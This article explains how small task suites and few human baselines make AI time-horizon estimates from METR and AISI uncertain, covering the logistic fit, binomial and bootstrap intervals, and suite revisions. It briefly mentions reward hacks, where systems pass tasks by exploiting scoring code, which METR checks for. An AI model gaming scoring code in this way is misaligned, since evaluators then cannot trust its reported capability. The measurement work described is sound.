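# Sample-size limits in AI evaluation: how few tasks and few human baselines affect reported capability levels

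## How tasks and human times become a capability figure

A time horizon expresses an AI system's capability as a length of human working time. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, its testers predict that it has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human two hours. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures them on cybersecurity tasks.

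The longest of these figures depend on very little data. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that the length of cyber tasks the leading systems could complete had been doubling every few months. AISI added that its longer estimates relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had few human baselines (timed attempts by skilled people) for those six. A larger set of long tasks might have been harder or easier for AI systems, which would have lowered or raised the estimates.

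### The procedure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out METR's method, and AISI follows the same outline. The method begins with a task suite, a fixed set of tasks that every system attempts. METR's first suite had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, at eight hours, is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster. Each task comes with code that scores the result. Similar tasks form a task family. For example, building a small crossword and building a larger one belong to the same family, because a system that can do one can often do the other.

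Skilled people then attempt the tasks while being timed. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and pays bonuses for success and for speed. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better. Some tasks have no valid timed success, so their length is an expert estimate instead.

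Next, the evaluators connect an AI model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its successive steps, and run it several times independently on each task. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. METR has since reduced this to six, or roughly 1,000 runs for one evaluation, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR staff also check for reward hacks, in which a system passes by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the work.

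METR records every run as a pass or a fail. For tasks that produce a score between 0 and 1, it sets a threshold meant to represent human performance, usually the target score the human was trying to reach. A nearly finished solution below the threshold therefore counts the same as an abandoned one.

### The formula

Systems succeed less often as tasks get longer. To turn that pattern into one number, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

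p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted probability that the system completes a task, t is the task length, ln is the natural logarithm, and exp is the exponential function. For each system, the fit finds the 50% time horizon, h, and the slope, β, which sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, ln h − ln t is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

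The fit weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives:

80% time horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

For a system with h = 2 hours and β = 0.6, 1/β is about 1.67 and (1/4) to that power is about 0.1, so the 80% horizon is about a tenth of two hours, or 12 minutes. The same test results can therefore be reported as "two hours" or "12 minutes", depending on the reliability chosen. With a steeper slope of β = 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

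Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. The curve in the example is flatter, so the gap between its two horizons is wider. Anyone comparing figures first needs to check which percentage each one uses, because AISI's May 2026 post focuses on the 80% horizon, while METR publishes both.

Two numbers, h and β, describe the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. One of the paper's main authors pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that a system can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon after getting better at very long tasks, the kind it solves a fifth of the time. The new successes flatten the curve, which lowers β, and the factor (1/4)^(1/β) can shrink by a larger proportion than h grows.

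The formula also assumes that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always raises its difficulty by the same amount, whether from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to five hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without this assumption. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly as the formula assumes at other lengths. By their estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

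### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon are the hours a task takes people. They indicate how difficult the task is, not how long an AI system can work unattended. According to METR, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Short jobs also do not add up to a long horizon, because METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

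A system can complete some tasks longer than its 50% time horizon and fail some shorter ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research organisation that collects data on AI, incorrectly describes the horizon as the longest task a system can complete before giving the correct procedure. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper but solved several tasks of more than four hours. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded on every run for about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

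The figure also applies to only one kind of work. In the January 2026 note, the METR author reported that the same method gives fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

### Four samples that can be too small

A time horizon is an estimate from samples of tasks, runs and human baselines. A claim about how fast horizons are growing also depends on a sample of AI models. Any of these samples can be too small, and enlarging one does little to make up for a shortage in another.

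The number of tasks matters most near the horizon. Kwa and colleagues explain that an accurate measurement needs many tasks of about that length, on which the system succeeds at about the stated rate. Suppose a suite has six eight-hour tasks. The formula gives the system in the example above a 30% chance on each, so it should solve 1.8 on average. A system with the same slope and twice the horizon should solve 2.4, a difference of about half a task that chance alone could easily produce or hide. Shorter tasks also affect the fit, but they do little to distinguish two systems that both solve nearly all of them.

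If a suite happens to contain easy long tasks, every system that attempts them gets a higher time horizon. Because this error is shared across systems, Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate of time horizons more than the horizon of any particular model.

The cheapest remedy is to run each task more times. This averages out chance variation in a system's results on each task, but it doesn't show how the system would do on tasks outside the suite. Runs on the same task also often turn out the same, so a thousand runs give far less information than a thousand independent observations. On about two thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, every run had the same outcome, and a seventh run would most likely have repeated the first six.

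Human baselines determine the length assigned to each task. If the people who attempted a task happened to be slow, its length is overestimated for every AI system. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this error. METR calculates them with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples task families, then tasks, then runs, and refits the curve each time, but treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, included the uncertainty in the human times and found that the intervals for individual systems widened by 14%.

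Where tasks are scarce, human baselines tend to be scarce too. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's suite has far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that the lengths of the long ones are more often guessed. The horizons of the strongest systems depend on those long tasks.

The doubling time, the period in which the best time horizon doubles, depends on the sample of AI models. Evaluators fit a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, so each model contributes a single point. They can write more tasks and hire more people, but they have to wait for developers to release more leading models. Kwa and colleagues had 12 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days. Only seven of those models dated from 2024 or 2025, and they expressed low confidence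 in the faster trend through those seven alone. Short trends are unstable. In an exploratory analysis on METR's longer tasks, the doubling time was about six months for models from 2023 onward and about three months for models from 2024 alone.

### Sampling error and representativeness

Each of these shortages causes sampling error, the gap between an estimate and the value evaluators would find with an unlimited supply of the same kinds of tasks, runs, people and models. Whether the tasks resemble real work is a separate question. AISI, for example, estimates the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 16 minutes, but only for cyber tasks that resemble those in its own suite. Testing on more tasks of the same kind would make that estimate more precise, but would not show how often tasks in a real cyberattack resemble those in the suite.

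Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks are from real work. They scored all but the shortest group of tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 properties common in real projects, such as a limited resource that one cannot replenish or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict.

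A bootstrap resamples only the tasks already in the suite. The suite has no task with a messiness score of 12, so the confidence interval doesn't reflect how systems do on tasks that messy. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of their tasks as on the cleaner half. This is some reassurance about the growth rate, but only for tasks within the range they tested.

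Data from inside AI companies suggest that the gap could be large. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of its own research tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight hours. METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early that year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites such data as evidence that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research. He partly blames task selection, because tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong tend to be clearly defined.

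Naam's explanation is plausible, but the two sets of hours may not measure the same thing. OpenAI's are estimates, and METR's come largely from people who had never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues gave a few issues from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI estimated how long its own staff would take, a task it lists at three hours could be much longer by METR's measure. The variation by type of work is stronger evidence for Naam's explanation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models to users. A suite with the wrong mix of work could therefore give a badly wrong capability figure even if it had thousands of tasks.

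METR has begun to change its mix of tasks. Its newest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, AI models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful.

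Tasks like that are closer to real research, but a person has to grade every attempt. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that manual grading and long human baselines can make a large set of difficult, realistic tasks impractical to build. On a fixed budget, making tasks more realistic usually means having fewer of them, which increases sampling error.

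## What statistical theory says about small task sets

Probability theory shows how much sampling error a small task set produces. The simplest case is a pass rate, the share of tasks a system passes when it attempts each one once. A time horizon is a more complicated estimate that depends on pass rates at different task lengths, so uncertainty in those rates makes the time horizon uncertain too.

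### Six passes in six tasks

Statisticians treat the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this collection the super-population. The true pass rate is the share of the whole collection that the system would pass. If the evaluators have n independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is:

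standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a pass rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. For a system that passes half its tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 20 points with six.

The usual 95% confidence interval is the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This formula is unreliable with only six tasks. If a system passes three of them, the interval is 10% to 90%. If it passes five, the interval is 54% to 113%, although a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. If it passes all six, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that six tasks are enough to show the system never fails.

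The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, avoids the problem. At the 95% level, it includes every true pass rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a score as high as the one observed and at least a 2.5% chance of a score as low. A system with a true pass rate of p passes six independent tasks with probability p⁶, which equals 0.025 when p = 0.541. The interval for six passes in six tasks therefore runs from about 54% to 100%, so a system with a perfect score could still fail almost half of all such tasks.

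Longer perfect records narrow the range slowly. Fifteen passes in 15 tasks give a lower limit of 78%, and 100 in 100 give 96%.

Good test sets are often small for practical reasons. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, points out that new problems are expensive to write and that published ones can leak into training data. Evaluators therefore like newly written problems, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six a year. If those six were a random sample of olympiad problems, a system that solved them all would still have a 95% confidence interval for its success rate starting at 54%.

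### Why the normal approximation fails

A procedure for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The share of repetitions in which they actually do is the procedure's coverage. Statisticians can measure coverage in simulations, where they choose the true value themselves.

The rule of 1.96 standard errors comes from the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Six tasks can produce only seven different scores, and if the true rate is close to 0 or 100%, those scores cluster at one end instead of forming a bell curve. The standard error also comes from the same few results as the pass rate, so a lucky series of passes both raises the estimate and narrows the interval.

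In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), and they repeated the whole process five times. Intervals based on the normal approximation were too narrow, especially in small evaluations. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Simple bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, were also too narrow. If a model passes all six tasks in an evaluation, every resample also contains six passes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

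Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports a similar study for evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations. It covered 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%. The coverage of intervals meant to reach 95% was:

| Number of tasks | Normal interval | Bootstrap interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
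| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

These simulations are a severe test because seven of the 12 pass rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. A system with a true rate of 98% passes all 15 tasks about three times in four, and the normal interval then shrinks to exactly 100% and misses the true rate. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the normal interval did better than in the simulations, with 84.9% coverage at 15 tasks, compared with 96.1% for the Wilson interval. The simulations are still relevant to the strongest AI systems, which pass almost every task in some parts of a suite.

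The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed rate. A candidate rate of 70%, for example, has a standard error above zero even if the system passed every task, so the interval can't shrink to a single point. For six passes in six tasks, it runs from 61% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which assumes at first that all pass rates are equally likely and then updates that assumption with the results. For six passes in six, the Bayesian interval is 59% to 99.6%. Their simulations gave this method some advantage because they used true rates drawn from the same even distribution that the method assumes. When they tried other distributions, it generally still did at least as well as the normal interval. They consider the exact binomial interval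 safe but wider than necessary, and in Arawjo's simulations it had 98.6% coverage at 15 tasks. For six passes in six, the lower limit ranges from 54% to 61% across these three methods, a small difference compared with the uncertainty that remains under any of them.

Miller recommends the normal approximation, but most of his examples have thousands of questions, and at that size the methods agree. Evaluations that rest on a few long tasks are much smaller. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 tasks, and evalstats doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15. The 15-task minimum is partly a judgement call, but six tasks is far below it.

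### Why repeated runs do not replace tasks

If a system attempts six tasks six times each and always passes, it has 36 passes. If those passes came from 36 independent tasks, the exact interval would start at 90%. But the evaluators have seen only six tasks, and the system might always fail a seventh.

Miller splits the variance of a pass rate into variation from the choice of tasks and chance variation between runs on the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second part, while adding tasks reduces both.

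The effective sample size puts a number on this. If n results all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the average as this many independent results:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ is the share of the total variance in run outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if the system has the same chance of success on every task, and 1 if all runs on any given task end the same way.

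In one of Miller's examples, the system's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. That makes ρ one third, so six runs of one task count as 6/(1 + 5/3) = 2.25 independent runs. Even a thousand runs per task would count as fewer than three, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ. Six tasks with six runs each would count as 13.5 independent results, while the same number of runs spread over 36 tasks would count as 36.

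Results on real tasks can be even more repetitive. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If it had an even chance on each of the rest, ρ would be two thirds, and six runs of a task would give as much information as about 1.4 independent results. These figures are rough, because a system with a 90% chance on a task still passes all six runs about half the time. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 always passed may therefore not be certain passes, in which case ρ would be lower.

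For many AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian checked whether all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome. If runs were independent and the curve fitted to task length gave the right chance of success on each task, the outcomes would all match in about 60% of system-task pairs, because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given system. They matched in 83%. Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for a particular system. The curve may give two tasks a 50% chance each when the system always passes one and always fails the other.

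Nguyen and Fithian note that the curve can still be about right even if the runs are not independent. But the confidence interval will be too narrow if evaluators count every run as independent evidence.

Making a system more consistent doesn't help either. Miller warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to get steadier scores. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is again spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so every run on a question gives the same result. With one run per question, the uncertainty about its average score is the same as before. With several runs, the uncertainty is greater than before because the extra runs no longer add information.

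### Task families

The same formula applies to tasks in one family, whose results are also correlated. Three versions of a crossword-building task whose results have a correlation of 0.5 would provide as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent tasks.

Miller brought the standard remedy, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to AI evaluation. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adjusts it for every pair of results in the same family. A pair increases the variance if both results are on the same side of the average and reduces it if they are on opposite sides.

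The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, as one would expect with a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which repeats each maths question in several languages, the error grew by a factor of 1.9. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only 10%, so evaluators can't assume one correction for every test.

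Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in 79 families in METR's current suite. If a model always passed or failed all the tasks in a family together, the suite would provide at most 79 independent observations. The problem is more serious for long tasks because there are so few of them. Six long tasks from three families might provide little more information than three independent tasks.

Clustered standard errors are unreliable in small evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which each group of questions had its own pass rate, and found that intervals from clustered standard errors were still too narrow when there were few data. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. This model had an advantage because the data were simulated from it, but the researchers knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such data.

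### The hierarchical bootstrap

METR's hierarchical bootstrap deals with families and repeated runs together. It works as follows:

1. Draw task families at random until there are as many as in the original suite. Each family goes back into the pool after every draw, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, draw from its recorded runs in the same way.
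4. Fit the logistic curve to the resampled results and record the time horizon.
5. Repeat all this many times, usually thousands. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the confidence interval.

When a horizon depends on only a few families, it varies a lot between resamples, so the interval is wide. For example, if two of a suite's 79 families contained all its long tasks, about 13% of resamples would have no long tasks. A bootstrap that resampled only the runs would keep every task in every resample, so it would not capture this uncertainty.

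The method still omits several kinds of error. It treats the human times as exact and can't represent tasks unlike those in the suite. It also fits the same S-shaped curve to every resample, so a wrong shape would affect all of them. Nguyen and Fithian tried a more flexible curve, and some of their horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

The bootstrap also doesn't account for judgements that METR's staff make before the resampling. They choose a scaffold for each model and decide which suspicious runs count as reward hacks, and a different decision could change a system's horizon.

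The poor coverage of bootstrap intervals in the simulations above is a reason for further caution about time horizons. The 69% figure doesn't carry over directly, because those simulations were of plain pass rates and a horizon in the middle of METR's suite draws on far more than 15 tasks. The simulations are a much closer comparison near the top of the suite, where a few long tasks have most of the influence on the estimate.

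Two systems' separate intervals can also overlap even when there is strong evidence that one system is better. If both systems attempt the same tasks, the choice of tasks affects their scores in similar ways, and comparing them task by task removes much of this shared variation. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, task-by-task comparison halves the variance of the difference.

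### Why the upper limit runs away

The interval becomes very lopsided when a system passes nearly every long task. A simple calculation with six eight-hour tasks shows why. Assume that the slope is already known to be β = 1. Rearranging the time-horizon formula then turns a pass rate of p on these tasks into a 50% horizon of 8 × p/(1 − p) hours. Applying this to both ends of the exact binomial interval gives:

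| Passes in six tasks | 95% interval for the pass rate | 95% interval for the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% to 88% | 1.1 to 60 hours |
| 4 | 22% to 96% | 2.3 to 177 hours |
| 5 | 36% to 99.6% | 4.5 to about 1,900 hours |
| 6 | 54% to 100% | 9.4 hours upwards, with no upper limit |

The formula divides by 1 − p, the failure rate, so results consistent with a failure rate of zero set no upper limit on the horizon. A system with a 16-hour horizon would have a 9% chance of passing all six tasks, compared with 49% for a 64-hour horizon and 94% for an 800-hour horizon. A longer horizon always makes six passes more likely, so only failures can be evidence against a long horizon. Six passes still give a useful lower limit, because they are strong evidence against a horizon of, say, four hours.

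A flatter curve raises the upper limit even further. With five passes in six, lowering β to 0.6 raises it from about 1,900 hours to about 72,000, or about 36 years of full-time work.

In a real evaluation, the fit also includes shorter tasks, and failures on those help to estimate the slope. But they may not help much in estimating the task length at which the success rate finally falls. If a system fails one task in 20 at every length, because of careless mistakes or faulty scoring, its fitted curve is almost flat throughout the suite and reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task, where the evaluators have no results.

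The hierarchical bootstrap has the same difficulty. If a system's only failures are in one of 79 families, about 37% of resamples will contain no failures. The share is 13% with failures in two families, 5% with three, and just under 2% with four. The best-fitting horizon for a resample without failures is infinite, and the upper end of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of the resampled horizons exceed. The upper limit is therefore infinite if the failures are in three families or fewer.

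When a resample contains no failures, fitting programs often still give a finite horizon because they include regularisation, a penalty on extreme curves. The size of that horizon then depends on the strength of the penalty. In March 2026, METR corrected a regularisation mistake that had affected its published measurements. It now also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

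Estimates at very high reliability are also limited by how few failures they rest on. METR doesn't publish 99% time horizons, partly because they would need many more tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones. At a 99% success rate, a system should fail only one task in a set of 100, so one task with faulty scoring could double the number of failures.

To bring down the upper limit of a 50% horizon, evaluators need tasks that are hard enough for the system to fail.

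## METR's software tasks: how few are long, and how wide the intervals became

METR's software suite has always had few long tasks. The first version, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, of which 14 took people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length (METR, 2026).

The 228 tasks come from three collections. A set called SWAA supplies the 66 shortest, which take a person between a second and about a minute. HCAST, METR's main collection of software engineering, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, supplies 157. The other five come from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems that each take about a day. The suite breaks down by length as follows:

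| Task length | Tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 | Share of the suite |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about a minute (SWAA) | 66 | 29% |
| Longer than that, but under 8 hours | 131 | 57% |
| 8 hours to just under 16 hours | 26 | 11% |
| 16 hours or more | 5 | 2% |

Most tasks in the suite therefore provide little information about a system that can already do a day's work. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only a few of them.

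### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The shortage of long tasks was a problem even before any system's horizon reached eight hours. During 2025, the horizons of the leading systems rose from about one hour to about four, and the first suite had only 14 tasks in that range. (It also happened to have 14 tasks of eight hours or more.) Late that year, critics objected that 14 tasks could not support the conclusions about investment, research priorities and the arrival of human-level AI that people were drawing from METR's chart.

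One of their examples was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose 50% horizon METR first put at 59 minutes. The model had passed about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which on its own would suggest a horizon of more than an hour. But it had failed all six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. By the exact binomial method, failing all six is compatible with a true pass rate as high as 46%.

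Most of the six were also capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model may have been weak at cybersecurity rather than at long tasks, and six tasks are too few to tell which.

The critics also worried that developers could raise their scores without making their systems more capable in general. METR had published short descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and those between one and four hours long were mostly capture-the-flag exercises and machine-learning engineering. A company could train its model on many similar problems even without METR's chart in mind, since companies want to sell models that are good at engineering. The critics didn't claim that any company had set out to raise its score this way.

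A simplified calculation shows how much a few tasks could matter. Suppose all 14 tasks take two hours, the slope is 1, and no other tasks affect the fit. A system that passes seven of them has a 50% horizon of two hours. If it passes nine, its horizon is 2 × 9/5 = 3.6 hours. On a trend that doubles every seven months, those two extra passes equal about six months of progress. In a real fit, tasks of other lengths would reduce the jump but not remove it.

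Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, responded to such criticisms in his January 2026 note for METR. He agreed that the horizon estimates for individual models were imprecise. At the time, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He also thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

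His defence was that the researchers had built the suite to estimate a long-run trend. Writing tasks and timing people on them is very expensive, so they did only enough work to get a sufficiently robust result and prioritised the quality of tasks over the number.

The arithmetic supports him on the long-run trend. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at about two seconds. Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours is about 13 doublings longer. If the Opus 4.5 figure were wrong by a factor of two, the count would change by one, which would barely change the average pace over six years.

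It doesn't support comparisons between neighbouring models. On the first suite, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were about one doubling apart, so an error of one doubling could erase the gap or widen it to two. Kwa noted that errors affecting both models alike partly cancel, but he thought this made comparisons only a bit more precise.

Putting quality first was also reasonable, judging by how many faults METR later found. While preparing the new suite, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of the set in total. The reasons were generally that the instructions were confusing, the scoring code had errors, or a system could easily cheat. The set's makers had kept it small to keep its quality high, and a larger set built more hastily would probably have had more faults.

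By the time he wrote the note, Kwa thought the suite, once large enough, was becoming too small. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two, so a suite goes out of date in about that time.

### What the larger suite changed

Time Horizon 1.1 allows a rare test of how much extra tasks help, because METR evaluated some models on both suites. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns show the ratio of each interval's upper limit to its lower limit.

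| Model | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Ratio, first suite | Ratio, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
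| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | 11.5 | 4.3 |

The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by only 11%, but its interval shrank dramatically. On the first suite, the upper limit was 11.5 times the lower one. On the new suite, it was 4.3 times. (The old upper limit of 1,268 minutes is slightly above the 20 hours 25 minutes in Kwa's note. METR's bootstrap draws at random, so the ends of an interval can move a little each time someone repeats the calculation.)

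No other model's interval narrowed nearly as much. The intervals for o3 and Opus 4 narrowed somewhat, GPT-5's kept the same proportions, and those for the two versions of GPT-4 became slightly wider. This pattern would be expected if the new long tasks caused most of the narrowing. GPT-4 fails nearly all long tasks, so another 17 of them add little information about where its success rate crosses 50%. Opus 4.5 was the only model in the table whose horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks in the first suite.

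The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed more than the square-root rule predicts. The number of long tasks rose by a factor of 2.2, which should make an interval about 1.5 times narrower on a logarithmic scale. The part below the estimate shrank by about that much, but the part above shrank by a factor of 1.8. The old upper limit was far above the estimate because the model had failed too few tasks, so adding tasks it could fail lowered that limit by more than the rule predicts.

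At the same time, METR changed the human time for 26 tasks, half of which also had a new definition. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

METR checked the effect of the software by running five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes in Vivaria, with an interval from 104 to 1,285, and 270 minutes in Inspect, with an interval from 106 to 1,258, so changing the software barely narrowed the interval. Some other estimates changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while GPT-4o fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. A task-by-task comparison found that GPT-4o and o3 did better in Vivaria by more than chance would explain. METR suspects that these two models respond to details of the scaffold, including the wording of prompts.

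The revised tasks are harder to rule out as a cause. METR did not publish results with the new tasks added and the old ones left unrevised, so the narrowing may be partly due to better instructions and corrected times. The most important result also comes from a single model. Still, the pattern across the table fits METR's explanation that the extra tasks tightened the estimates, especially at the upper end.

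METR's estimates moved when the task suite changed, so a narrower interval did not mean that METR was measuring exactly the same thing more precisely. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The later GPT-4 version fell to 3.6 minutes, just below the lower limit of its old interval. That is a large change, because METR's intervals describe how much an estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and a partly new set should usually move it less. The new suite kept 155 of the original tasks, 102 of them unchanged.

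METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that the super-population changed along with the sample. All 73 were HCAST tasks that the first suite had left out and that later passed quality checks, and METR had no strict rule for choosing them. The change also made progress look faster, because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones.

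### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

The gain in precision at the top of the suite lasted about three weeks. METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026 and added Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, to its chart on 20 February. Lee reported that by April METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was about 13 times the lower, a wider spread than Opus 4.5 had on the old suite.

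Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The longest take people about 30 hours. In one of them, the solver has to fix a four-wheeled robot's control software so that the robot follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip. The interval's upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest tasks, so it depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond them.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight hours or 20. The 14.5 hours he recalled was probably the figure from before METR's March correction. Becker's colleague David Rein wrote on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

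The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Many people took this as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee pointed out that the doubling might be a statistical artefact. GPT-5.2's estimate of about six hours lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 did better on the same tasks, so it was probably the more capable model, but the size of the improvement was very uncertain, and whether progress was speeding up depends on that size.

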